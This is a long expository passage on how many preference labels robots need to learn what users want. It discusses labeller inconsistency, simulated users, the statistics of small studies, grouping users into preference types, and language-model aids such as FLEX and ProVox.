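Participants took longer to give the better answers, spending 1,350 seconds on the pairs with the ordinary interface and 1,877 seconds with FARPLS, or about 12 and 16 seconds per pair. At the error rates above, a label carries at most 0.47 bits with the ordinary interface and 0.68 bits with FARPLS, or about 2.4 and 2.5 bits per minute. So FARPLS reduced the number of labels a robot would need but hardly changed the time a person would have to spend. Participants also found the work less boring with FARPLS, which may matter more to someone who can stop whenever they like.

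The estimate of 12% is probably too low, because the formula counts the same wrong answer given twice as two correct answers. This can happen when someone overlooks a collision both times. One participant in an earlier trial of the ordinary interface did not notice a slight collision between the can and the table. However, some inconsistent answers will concern pairs that the person likes about equally, and these do little harm.

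Individual consistency scores are much less precise than the averages because each rests on only ten repeats. If everyone using the ordinary interface had a true consistency of 79%, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual standard deviation was 0.15, so there is little evidence that these people differed in consistency. With FARPLS, chance would give 0.10 and the actual figure was 0.16, so real differences are more likely there. Someone who is consistent on eight of ten repeats could have a true rate anywhere between 49% and 94%. A robot would need far more than ten repeated questions to estimate one user's β, and it would learn nothing new about what the user wants from those repeats.

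Asking people how sure they are is not a good substitute for measuring their consistency. Participants rated their confidence on a 1-to-7 scale at 4.81 with the ordinary interface and 5.29 with FARPLS. The difference was not significant, although one group was clearly more consistent than the other.

### Preferences that change with the task and over time

An inconsistent answer can also mean that the person has learned something. In the earlier trial by Lyu and colleagues, in which 12 people labelled 36 pairs each, one participant began by marking down any robot that knocked the can over, because he assumed it could not pick the can up again. After he saw a robot do so, he cared less about collisions. His first answers were honest, but they no longer matched his preference. Other participants could not say how much the length of the arm's path mattered until they had seen how much it varied.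 A robot that gives the first ten labels the same weight as the last ten will learn a mixture of a person's earlier and later preferences.

A robot can need more new labels when the task changes than when the user's preferences change. Given the differences that Hertel and colleagues found between tasks, a robot that needs 15 labels for one task may need 150 for ten. The parts of a preference that stay the same across tasks, such as the wish for smooth motion, need to be learned only once. Preferences may also depend on the surroundings within one task. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) starts from the premise that people's preferences for how a robot moves around them change and may depend on context. The robot's policy takes the weights on its objectives as an input, so the robot can change its behaviour without new training. In *Interpreting Context-Aware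 Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot stores the user's rules and combines them with what it knows about its surroundings to set new weights for each situation. Someone could then say once that the robot should keep its distance in narrow corridors, instead of labelling trajectories in every corridor.

These methods let the robot change its behaviour cheaply, but it still has to notice that the person's wishes have changed. One way is to give old answers less weight. Losey and O'Malley suggest such a forgetting factor for people whose teaching strategy changes, and the same idea works for preferences. If the robot multiplies the weight of every earlier answer by 0.95 each time it gets a new one, the total weight of all its answers can never exceed

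1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

However many labels the user gives, the robot has about as much information as 20 fresh ones would provide. That is just below the minimum of 21 for a robot with four weights and a user who is wrong 12% of the time. A factor of 0.98 raises the limit to 50, but the robot then takes longer to follow a real change. The designer has to guess how quickly people change their minds, with little evidence to go on. Over the five sessions run by Ayub and colleagues, people did not significantly change how often they taught the robot or retaught objects it had got wrong, but each session covered new objects and lasted less than half an hour. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026) tuned a walking aid from each wearer's feedback and left the effect of longer use on the wearer's trade-offs to future work.

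### What simulated users leave out

Most of the evidence on how many labels are enough comes from simulated users, so it depends on how well their errors resemble those of people. The usual reference is B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2021 to replace the perfect simulated user with imperfect ones. It uses the familiar choice model, with one change to how the user adds up the reward over a segment of H steps:

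S = sum over t of γ^(H − t) × reward at step t

With γ = 1 and a very large β, this user always picks the segment with the higher total. By changing one setting at a time, a researcher can produce several kinds of flawed user:

- A noisy user has a lower β and makes most errors on close calls.
- A short-sighted user has a γ below 1 and mainly judges how a segment ends. With γ = 0.9, the first of 25 steps counts for only 8% as much as the last.
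- A careless user gives the opposite answer in a fixed share of cases, such as 10%, however clear the choice is.
- A user who skips queries gives no answer when neither segment achieves much.
- An undecided user calls two segments equal if their totals are close.

Researchers still test methods on simulated users with flaws. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique and colleagues (2026) tested a method for balancing several objectives, using simulated teachers who were short-sighted, strayed from the assumed preference or gave perturbed answers. The method still learned balanced and efficient behaviour.

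A noisy or careless B-Pref user makes each error independently of the others. If a careless user is wrong 12% of the time and the robot asks the same question five times, the majority answer is wrong only 1.4% of the time. A person who never notices the can touching the table will give the same wrong answer all five times. More labels from that person won't average out these errors, because they all come from overlooking the same feature. The short-sighted user also repeats its mistakes, but it does so because it gives too little weight to the start of a segment, not because it overlooks a feature such as a collision.

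Simulated users' settings also stay fixed from the first label to the last. People can get bored, as several of the 12 people in the earlier labelling trial did, or discover halfway through that a robot can pick up a fallen can. They can also prefer a lower-scoring segment because the higher-scoring one looks clumsy, as Cao's volunteers did. In a typical test, all the simulated users in a run share one reward function, so the results don't reflect differences in what people want. Researchers can vary the reward function from user to user, as Bıyık and colleagues did by drawing random weights, but random weights don't show how real wishes are spread. The number of labels that is enough for simulated users is therefore best read as a lower estimate for people.

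### What 11 or 21 participants can show

Studies with real people avoid these problems but are usually small. Suppose a method fails for a share p of all users, where failure means that the robot ends up with behaviour the user would reject. If the n participants are a random sample of users, the chance that the method works for every one of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a perfect result is

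p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the method succeeded with all 11 participants, it could still fail for up to 24% of people. This upper limit can also be calculated when one participant fails, although the formula is longer.

| Participants | Possible share of failures if none failed | Possible share of failures if one failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
| 11 | 24% | 36% |
| 15 | 18% | 28% |
| 21 | 13% | 21% |
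| 40 | 7% | 11% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

All figures are upper limits at 95% confidence. The study of stopping rules by Trinh and colleagues had 11 participants, and the pizza study by Candon and colleagues had 21. Neither study reported success with every participant, so the middle column is a best case for both.

A small study can still show that one method is better than another on average, especially if every participant tries both. Most studies in this field are designed to make that comparison, and 15 people can be plenty for it. But someone about to work next to a robot needs to know how likely it is to fail with them, which is hard to tell from an average.

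### An average can hide the people a robot fails

The table compares two invented teaching methods, each tested with ten users. It gives the alignment of the learned weights for each user, where −1 would mean that the robot learned the exact opposite of what the user wants.

| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | −0.96 | 0.76 |
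| Method Q | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

With method P, the robot has learned almost the opposite of what user 10 wants, even though the method has the better mean and its median of 0.945 looks even better. The cautious user from the handover example would have the same alignment as user 10 with a robot that had learned the hurried weights. That robot would choose handover A, which the cautious user likes least of the three.

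A good method can still produce such a result. User 10 may have misread the instructions and picked the worse trajectory each time, or the robot may have misinterpreted how they teach. If 10% of users have this problem, a study with 11 participants has a 31% chance of including none of them, and a study with 21 has an 11% chance. When one does take part, researchers may be tempted to treat that person as an outlier who did not follow the instructions. But people using a robot at home have no study instructions to follow, and those it fails to learn from still have to live with it.

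The average number of examples is misleading in the same way. Suppose ten users need 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 12, 20 and 44 labels before the robot behaves well enough for them. The mean is 13, but a robot that stops asking after 13 labels won't have learned enough for two of the ten. A manufacturer who wants a number that is enough for 90% of users has to look at the participants who needed the most labels. In a study of 11 people, there is a 31% chance that even the largest count is too low for 90% of users. A study needs 29 participants to have 95% confidence that its largest count is enough for at least 90% of users, and 59 to have the same confidence for 95% of users.

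### Who takes part, and what to report

All of these calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the robot, but most came from universities. The 40 people who taught object names were all students, aged 18 to 37, and 65% of them studied engineering or computer science. The 42 who labelled videos for Lyu and colleagues were aged 19 to 40, with an average of 23.4. Trinh's participants and the 25 in the *CRED* study also came from university campuses, and most of Candon's were students.

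Assembly workers and older people who need help at home are largely missing from these samples. Studies like these would get the same results whether a method worked for everyone over 70 or for none of them. Recruiting more students would narrow the interval but would not fix this problem. People who are used to screens and experiments may answer more consistently and be more patient with a slow robot, so the published numbers of examples could be too low for the people who most need a collaborative robot. But an experienced assembly worker may know better than a student how a part should arrive, and so need fewer labels to show it.

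Researchers can make small studies more useful by publishing each participant's result, as a row of figures or a dot on a chart, next to the average. They can also define failure beforehand and report the share of participants for whom the robot failed, with its upper limit. A practical definition is that the user prefers the robot's default behaviour to what it has learned, which researchers can test by showing the user both without saying which is which. At the error rate estimated above, a single answer would be wrong about 12% of the time. It is better to ask in three different situations and take the majority answer, which would be wrong about 4% of the time if the errors are independent.

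The number of examples each person needs is harder to measure, because a study that gives everyone 15 queries can't show who needed eight and who needed 40. The researcher has to keep asking until the robot passes a test with that person, up to a limit that participants will tolerate. With a limit of 30, for example, anyone whose robot still hasn't passed should be reported as "more than 30" instead of being left out of the results.

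## Can knowledge of other people reduce what a robot must ask of a new user?

A robot has usually worked with other people before it meets a new user. If people's preferences follow a pattern, the robot can start by favouring the common ones and ask questions to find out which of them the new user has. Pretraining on earlier tasks already saves labels by teaching the robot what tasks have in common, and learning what earlier users have in common could also save labels.

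Suppose a handover robot's users fall into four equally common types, who prefer handovers that are slow and distant, slow and close, fast and distant, or fast and close. The robot can show a slow and a fast handover at the same distance, then a near and a far one at the same speed, and two error-free answers will identify the user's type. Telling four types apart takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the robot needs at least four answers if 10% of them are wrong and eight if 20% are. By the earlier counting argument, learning the two weights without knowing these types takes at least five labels with no errors, eight if 10% are wrong and 15 if 20% are. Knowing the types therefore roughly halves the minimum number of questions, as long as the user belongs to one of them.

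### Sorting earlier users into types

Someone has to find the types first. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, started from the observation that people have many different preferences but follow only a few broad strategies when they work in a team. Their method takes recorded sequences in which human actions alternate with the robot actions that the person would like, and sorts them without any human help:

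1. The computer assumes a number of types and gives each one a random table, which says how likely each action is to follow each other action.
2. It assigns every sequence to the type whose table makes that sequence most probable.
3. It recalculates each table by counting the transitions in the sequences now assigned to it, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until no sequence changes type.

The computer did this 20 times for each number of types from two to ten, because the result depends on the random start. More types always fit the recordings better, so the researchers used a score that subtracts a penalty for each extra entry in the tables to choose the number of types. With six possible actions, each extra type adds 30 entries.

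The computer then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each type, and works out a policy that allows for the robot's uncertainty about the user's type. A newcomer starts by demonstrating a few sequences, unless their actions during the work give the robot enough clues to infer their type without demonstrations. Suppose there are two types, and after the person picks up a brush, the robot tilts a box with probability 0.8 in the first type and 0.2 in the second. If the robot initially considers both types equally likely, a newcomer who demonstrates this twice raises the odds of the first type to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

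In tests on data from people, the learned policies did about as well as policies based on an expert's hand-written model. They also coped better than earlier algorithms when people departed from the recorded sequences. *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which reused the four models in a simulation, reports that Nikolaidis and his co-authors later found four types among 15 people in a box-painting task. That is fewer than four people per type on average, and a type that makes up 5% of all users has a 46% chance of being absent from a group of 15. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept a fixed set of types for the sake of speed, since learning a good model of each person from scratch takes a very large amount of data.

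### Types of bookcase builder

Longer tasks make types harder to find, because almost no two people work in exactly the same order. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) recorded 20 people assembling an IKEA bookcase, and 18 finished. People can make the bookcase's 32 connections in more than 10²³ different orders.

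The robot's job was to bring parts, so which shelf someone fitted first didn't affect its task. The researchers therefore grouped consecutive connections that need the same parts into a single event, such as "fit the shelves". They sorted people by the order of their events and found three groups. Then they looked at how people worked within each event. Some people connected every shelf on one side before turning to the other side, while others finished both sides of a shelf before taking the next. The first kind of person needs a new shelf after two connections, and the second after four.

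To test the groups, Nemlekar's team left out one participant at a time, formed groups from the rest, and predicted which parts the left-out participant would need next.

| Method of grouping | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| By individual connections | 69.3% |
| By events | 79.6% |
| By events, then by order within each event | 82.0% |

Both improvements were statistically significant. They are averages over all 32 steps, and the robot saw more of the person's work with each step, so they don't show how well it predicts after one or two observations. Grouping by events helped mainly after step 12, when most people turned to the shelves, and the second level of grouping helped only after step 18. Two participants worked identically until step 12 and then took different routes, and every method got worse at that point. Until then, the robot couldn't have learned by watching which of the two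 it was working with. It could have found out by asking, if it had known that people diverge at that step.

Accuracy also fell for people who belonged to no group. The paper lists four among its 18 participants, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 45% for their share of all users. Some might have formed a group of their own in a larger sample. The researchers estimate that a task with n common preferences, usually three to five, requires recordings of n × m people, and that a larger m makes the groups more reliable.

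Nemlekar's team turned the assembly into an online game to test whether predictions save time. They formed groups from 20 players, then recruited 80 more, of whom 52 completed every round and the survey. These 52 took 55.8 seconds on average with help and 66.9 seconds without it, a saving of 17%. The game was an easier test than the bookcase because it was simple and all 20 original players followed the same overall order.

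The 82% comes from recordings, so the robot's actions could not affect what the person did next. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) gives reason to be wary of such tests. Patel and Chernova tested methods for household robots that act without instructions, using a language model to simulate a person who adapts to the robot. Methods that had done well against fixed models of people did much worse, and some made more work than they saved. The study covered household help rather than assembly, but Nemlekar and colleagues also say their method leaves out the robot's influence on the user.

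### From a short task to a longer one

A robot can also use general knowledge about people to learn more from a small amount of teaching. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) had people demonstrate their preferred order of work on a short practice task, then predicted the order the same people would choose when building a model aeroplane. The practice task had six steps and took 3.8 minutes on average, while the aeroplane had 17 steps and took 8.8 minutes.

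The two tasks have different parts, so a preference such as "propellers last" would not carry over. The researchers instead used six features that apply to any assembly task, drawing on research into how people economise on movement and effort. Two features record whether the person keeps working on the same part or with the same tool. The other four record whether the person does physically or mentally demanding steps early or late. For late steps the formula is

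feature = share of the task completed × effort of the step

Suppose a person has to drive in a short bolt, with an effort of 0.2, and a long bolt, with an effort of 0.9. If the short bolt comes at the start and the long one at the end, the feature adds up to 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. In the opposite order it adds up to 0.2. A person with a positive weight on this feature will leave the long bolt until last. Because the formula uses the share of the task completed instead of the step number, the weight applies equally well to a task with six steps or 17.

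One short demonstration can't determine six weights precisely. Six steps have at most 720 orders, so their order carries at most 9.5 bits, while learning six weights to within 10 degrees requires 15.2 bits by the earlier counting argument. But the robot only needs to bring the right part, and many sets of weights predict the same next step. The researchers report that the weights learned from the short task allowed accurate predictions for the aeroplane.

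The method assumes that a person weighs effort and movement the same way in both tasks. This may hold for two small assemblies on the same bench, but Hertel and colleagues found that a preference for smoothness did not carry over reliably between household tasks. The robot also has to know how much effort each step takes, for example from a survey. That adds questions, though other people could answer them once for all users.

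### Pooling labels from many users

When each user gives only a few labels and some of them are wrong, a robot can learn more by combining similar users' labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called PREC, in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. They also want few policies because powered leg exoskeletons for medical use in the United States need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which a manufacturer can do more easily for five policies than for one per customer.

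PREC uses simpler labels than the usual comparisons, since each user just marks a short segment of behaviour as good or bad. The computer first sets the labels aside and trains a network on everyone's segments to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. This gives it a compact description of behaviour that wrong labels cannot distort. It then alternates between two steps:

1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward function best explains that user's labels.
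2. It retrains each group's reward function on the labels of the users in it. Labels from everyone else count too, at 5% of the weight, so that a group with only two or three members does not learn their mistakes by heart.

After eight rounds, it trains one policy for each group.

Kim's team tested PREC with 30 simulated users, who each had their own weights on three features, such as stability and steady speed. Each user labelled the behaviour of four simulated walking and running robots, giving 50 labels for each of two robots and 100 for each of the other two. A robot that learned from each user separately had only 50 or 100 labels per user. With three groups of equal size, it would learn each group's reward function from 500 or 1,000 labels.

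With three or five groups and error-free labels, PREC scored higher than a single policy for everyone, separate learning for each user and the other methods tested. It did so for all four robots on three measures: the users' average score, the average score of the lowest-scoring 30%, and a measure that penalises inequality. The ranking largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. PREC also formed better groups than methods that estimated each user's preference separately and then grouped the estimates, probably because those estimates were unreliable.

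A score of 1 means the robot did perfectly on every feature the user cares about. The table gives the average over versions of PREC with two, three and five groups.

| Simulated robot | Labels per user | Average score, all users | Average score, lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 100 | 0.798 | 0.574 |
| Ant (four legs) | 100 | 0.468 | 0.165 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 50 | 0.766 | 0.585 |
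| Walker2d (two legs) | 50 | 0.577 | 0.481 |

The lowest-scoring users did much worse than average, especially with the Ant robot. Some of them may have wanted something the Ant can't do well, so their low scores need not have been caused by grouping.

The 30 users who received the policies had also provided the labels used to train them, so the results don't show how many labels a new user would have to give. The robot could assign a new user to a group with step 1 alone, which takes at least three error-free labels when there are five groups. How well this works for real users is unknown, and Kim and colleagues leave tests with real preferences and physical robots to future work.

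### Language models as a store of common preferences

Language models learn from the many texts in which people explain what they want and why, so they can fill in common preferences without recordings of earlier users of the robot. FLEX, which researchers at MIT and New York University describe in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses a language model to turn a single correction into a general rule.

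Suppose a robot carries coffee over a laptop and the user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX passes the correction to the language model GPT-4o, which can edit the robot's list of features by adding distance to the laptop, widening that feature to cover all electronic devices, and removing an irrelevant feature such as distance to a wooden bowl. The robot then also keeps coffee away from a phone, which the user never mentioned. A robot that learned only from demonstrations would need examples with phones, tablets and other devices to find the same rule.

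The researchers tested FLEX on a simulated arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. Each task had five stages, with one correction at each stage and new objects between stages. FLEX learned the preset reward function after one or two corrections and kept its high scores in later stages. A method that could only add features needed more corrections and got worse as irrelevant features built up.

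Twelve people from a university then typed their own corrections while they watched the simulated robot. The researchers had set the preference for each task and showed participants the trajectory the robot should follow, so participants weren't teaching it their own preferences. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher on task performance, understanding of their intent and avoiding unintended effects than the method that only adds features. Against a method that starts from a long list of features and removes some, only the difference in understanding was significant. The researchers also combined these corrections with expert demonstrations from a physical Franka arm, and FLEX had learned the preset preference by the end of the five stages. The figure of one or two corrections therefore applies to the simulated tests.

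It also leaves out the demonstrations, which the robot still needs in order to learn how much each feature matters. If someone types "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX infers only that the laptop matters, not that it should get a larger weight.

The language model made mistakes in 8.6% of trials when adding features to the list, 5.7% when widening them and 3.8% when removing them, with 105 separate trials of each edit. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

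A larger problem is that the model's guess about why someone gives a correction reflects what most people would mean. According to its paper, FLEX handles widely held preferences easily but breaks down for "personal or counterintuitive ones". For example, a user may want the cup kept away from one phone because it is charging at the edge of the table. If the robot applies this to all electronic devices, it may not put the cup under the coffee machine, and the user then has to give another correction.

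*ProVox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a language model can suggest without the user's own input. Before work begins, a user describes their goal in writing and teaches the robot a few named actions. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then suggests what the robot should do next. Twenty-six people watched a video of a robot packing three items into a bag, then spent up to 20 minutes on this preparation. The researchers counted how many of the model's suggested actions matched those in the video.

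| What the language model received | Helpful suggestions, on average |
|---|---|
| A general goal and the robot's basic actions | 0.44 |
| A general goal and the user's own actions | 2.76 |
| The user's goal and the robot's basic actions | 3.88 |
| The user's goal and the user's own actions | 8.96 |

The score of 0.44 understates the model's ability, because the general goal was only to help with a tabletop task and the model could not have known that the task was packing. But even when the model had the user's goal, the user's own actions more than doubled the number of helpful suggestions. People also used the same words differently. Five people taught an action called "pack", with three different meanings among them.

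In a second study, nine people packed three lunch bags with a real robot. They took 11.6 minutes with ProVox and 19.0 minutes with a robot that waited for instructions. The preparation took another 5.6 minutes, so the net saving on first use was 1.8 minutes. If the same preparation still works the next time, the saving grows to 7.4 minutes, so this approach suits a job that someone does every morning better than one they do once.

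### The person who fits no type

A user of the handover robot might care a great deal about distance and very little about speed, with weights of −0.1 on speed and 0.995 on distance. They would choose a slow handover over a fast one at the same distance, and a far handover over a near one at the same speed. The robot would conclude that they belong to the slow and distant type, whose weights are −0.71 and 0.71, and repeating the two questions a hundred times would only make it more certain.

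Now suppose the robot can choose between handover E, which is very fast and very far from the body, with features (0.9, 0.9), and handover F, which is slow and fairly close, with features (0.2, 0.3). The slow and distant type slightly prefers F, so the robot chooses it. This user would score E at 0.81 and F at 0.28, so the robot's choice loses about two thirds of the available reward.

The robot can discover the mistake by asking a question that breaks the pattern:

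| User | Slow over fast? | Far over near? | E over F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and distant type | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fast and distant type | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slow and close type | Yes | No | No |
| Fast and close type | No | No | Yes |
| This user | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If people never made mistakes, the third answer would prove that this user fits none of the types, but a real person might have slipped. The robot can allow for both possibilities by adding a fifth candidate, "none of these", which gives every answer a probability of one half. Suppose it starts with 20% belief in each candidate and assumes that 10% of answers are wrong. After this user answers each of the three questions once, its belief in "none of these" is 41%. That belief rises to 74% after 12 answers and 94% after 24. If the user instead belongs to the slow and distant type and makes one slip in 12 answers, the belief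 in "none of these" falls below 1%.

Two to four answers are enough to match most people to a known group, but it can take 12 or more to recognise someone who fits none of them. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the robot should ask varied questions that test the same point instead of repeating the same three.

A robot that looks only at how sure it is of a type will miss people who fit none of its types. It could be almost certain that "slow and distant" is the best of four types even when all four explain the person poorly. PREC has the same weakness because it only compares groups and always assigns the user to the best one. But the computer already calculates how probable a user's labels are under each group's reward function. If even the best group's function predicts those labels no better than a coin toss, the robot needs to learn that user's preferences individually.

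In the bookcase method, an even simpler warning sign is a score of zero for every group. Each score is the share of a group's members who began with the same events as the new user, so all are zero if nobody did. The method then chooses a group at random, but the robot could instead ask the person which part they want next. Nemlekar and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its confidence in a prediction to decide when to ask for more information, but they have not tested this.

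A robot that only watches the person can also mislead itself, because people may go along with what it does. If it keeps bringing shelves first, someone may start fitting shelves because they are there, and the robot will count this as evidence that it chose the right type. To avoid this, the robot could sometimes wait for the person to ask for a part, or give less weight to actions it prompted.

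If a user seems to fit no type, the robot can return to learning the weights directly. It doesn't have to start again if it has also used the user's answers to update a second belief, spread over all possible weights. In the example, the three answers already rule out every set of weights that favours speed or closeness, unless the user made a mistake, and the robot can choose its next questions to narrow down the rest. Because of the wrong start, the user has answered a few questions that were better at separating types than at measuring weights, and may have received some unwanted handovers.
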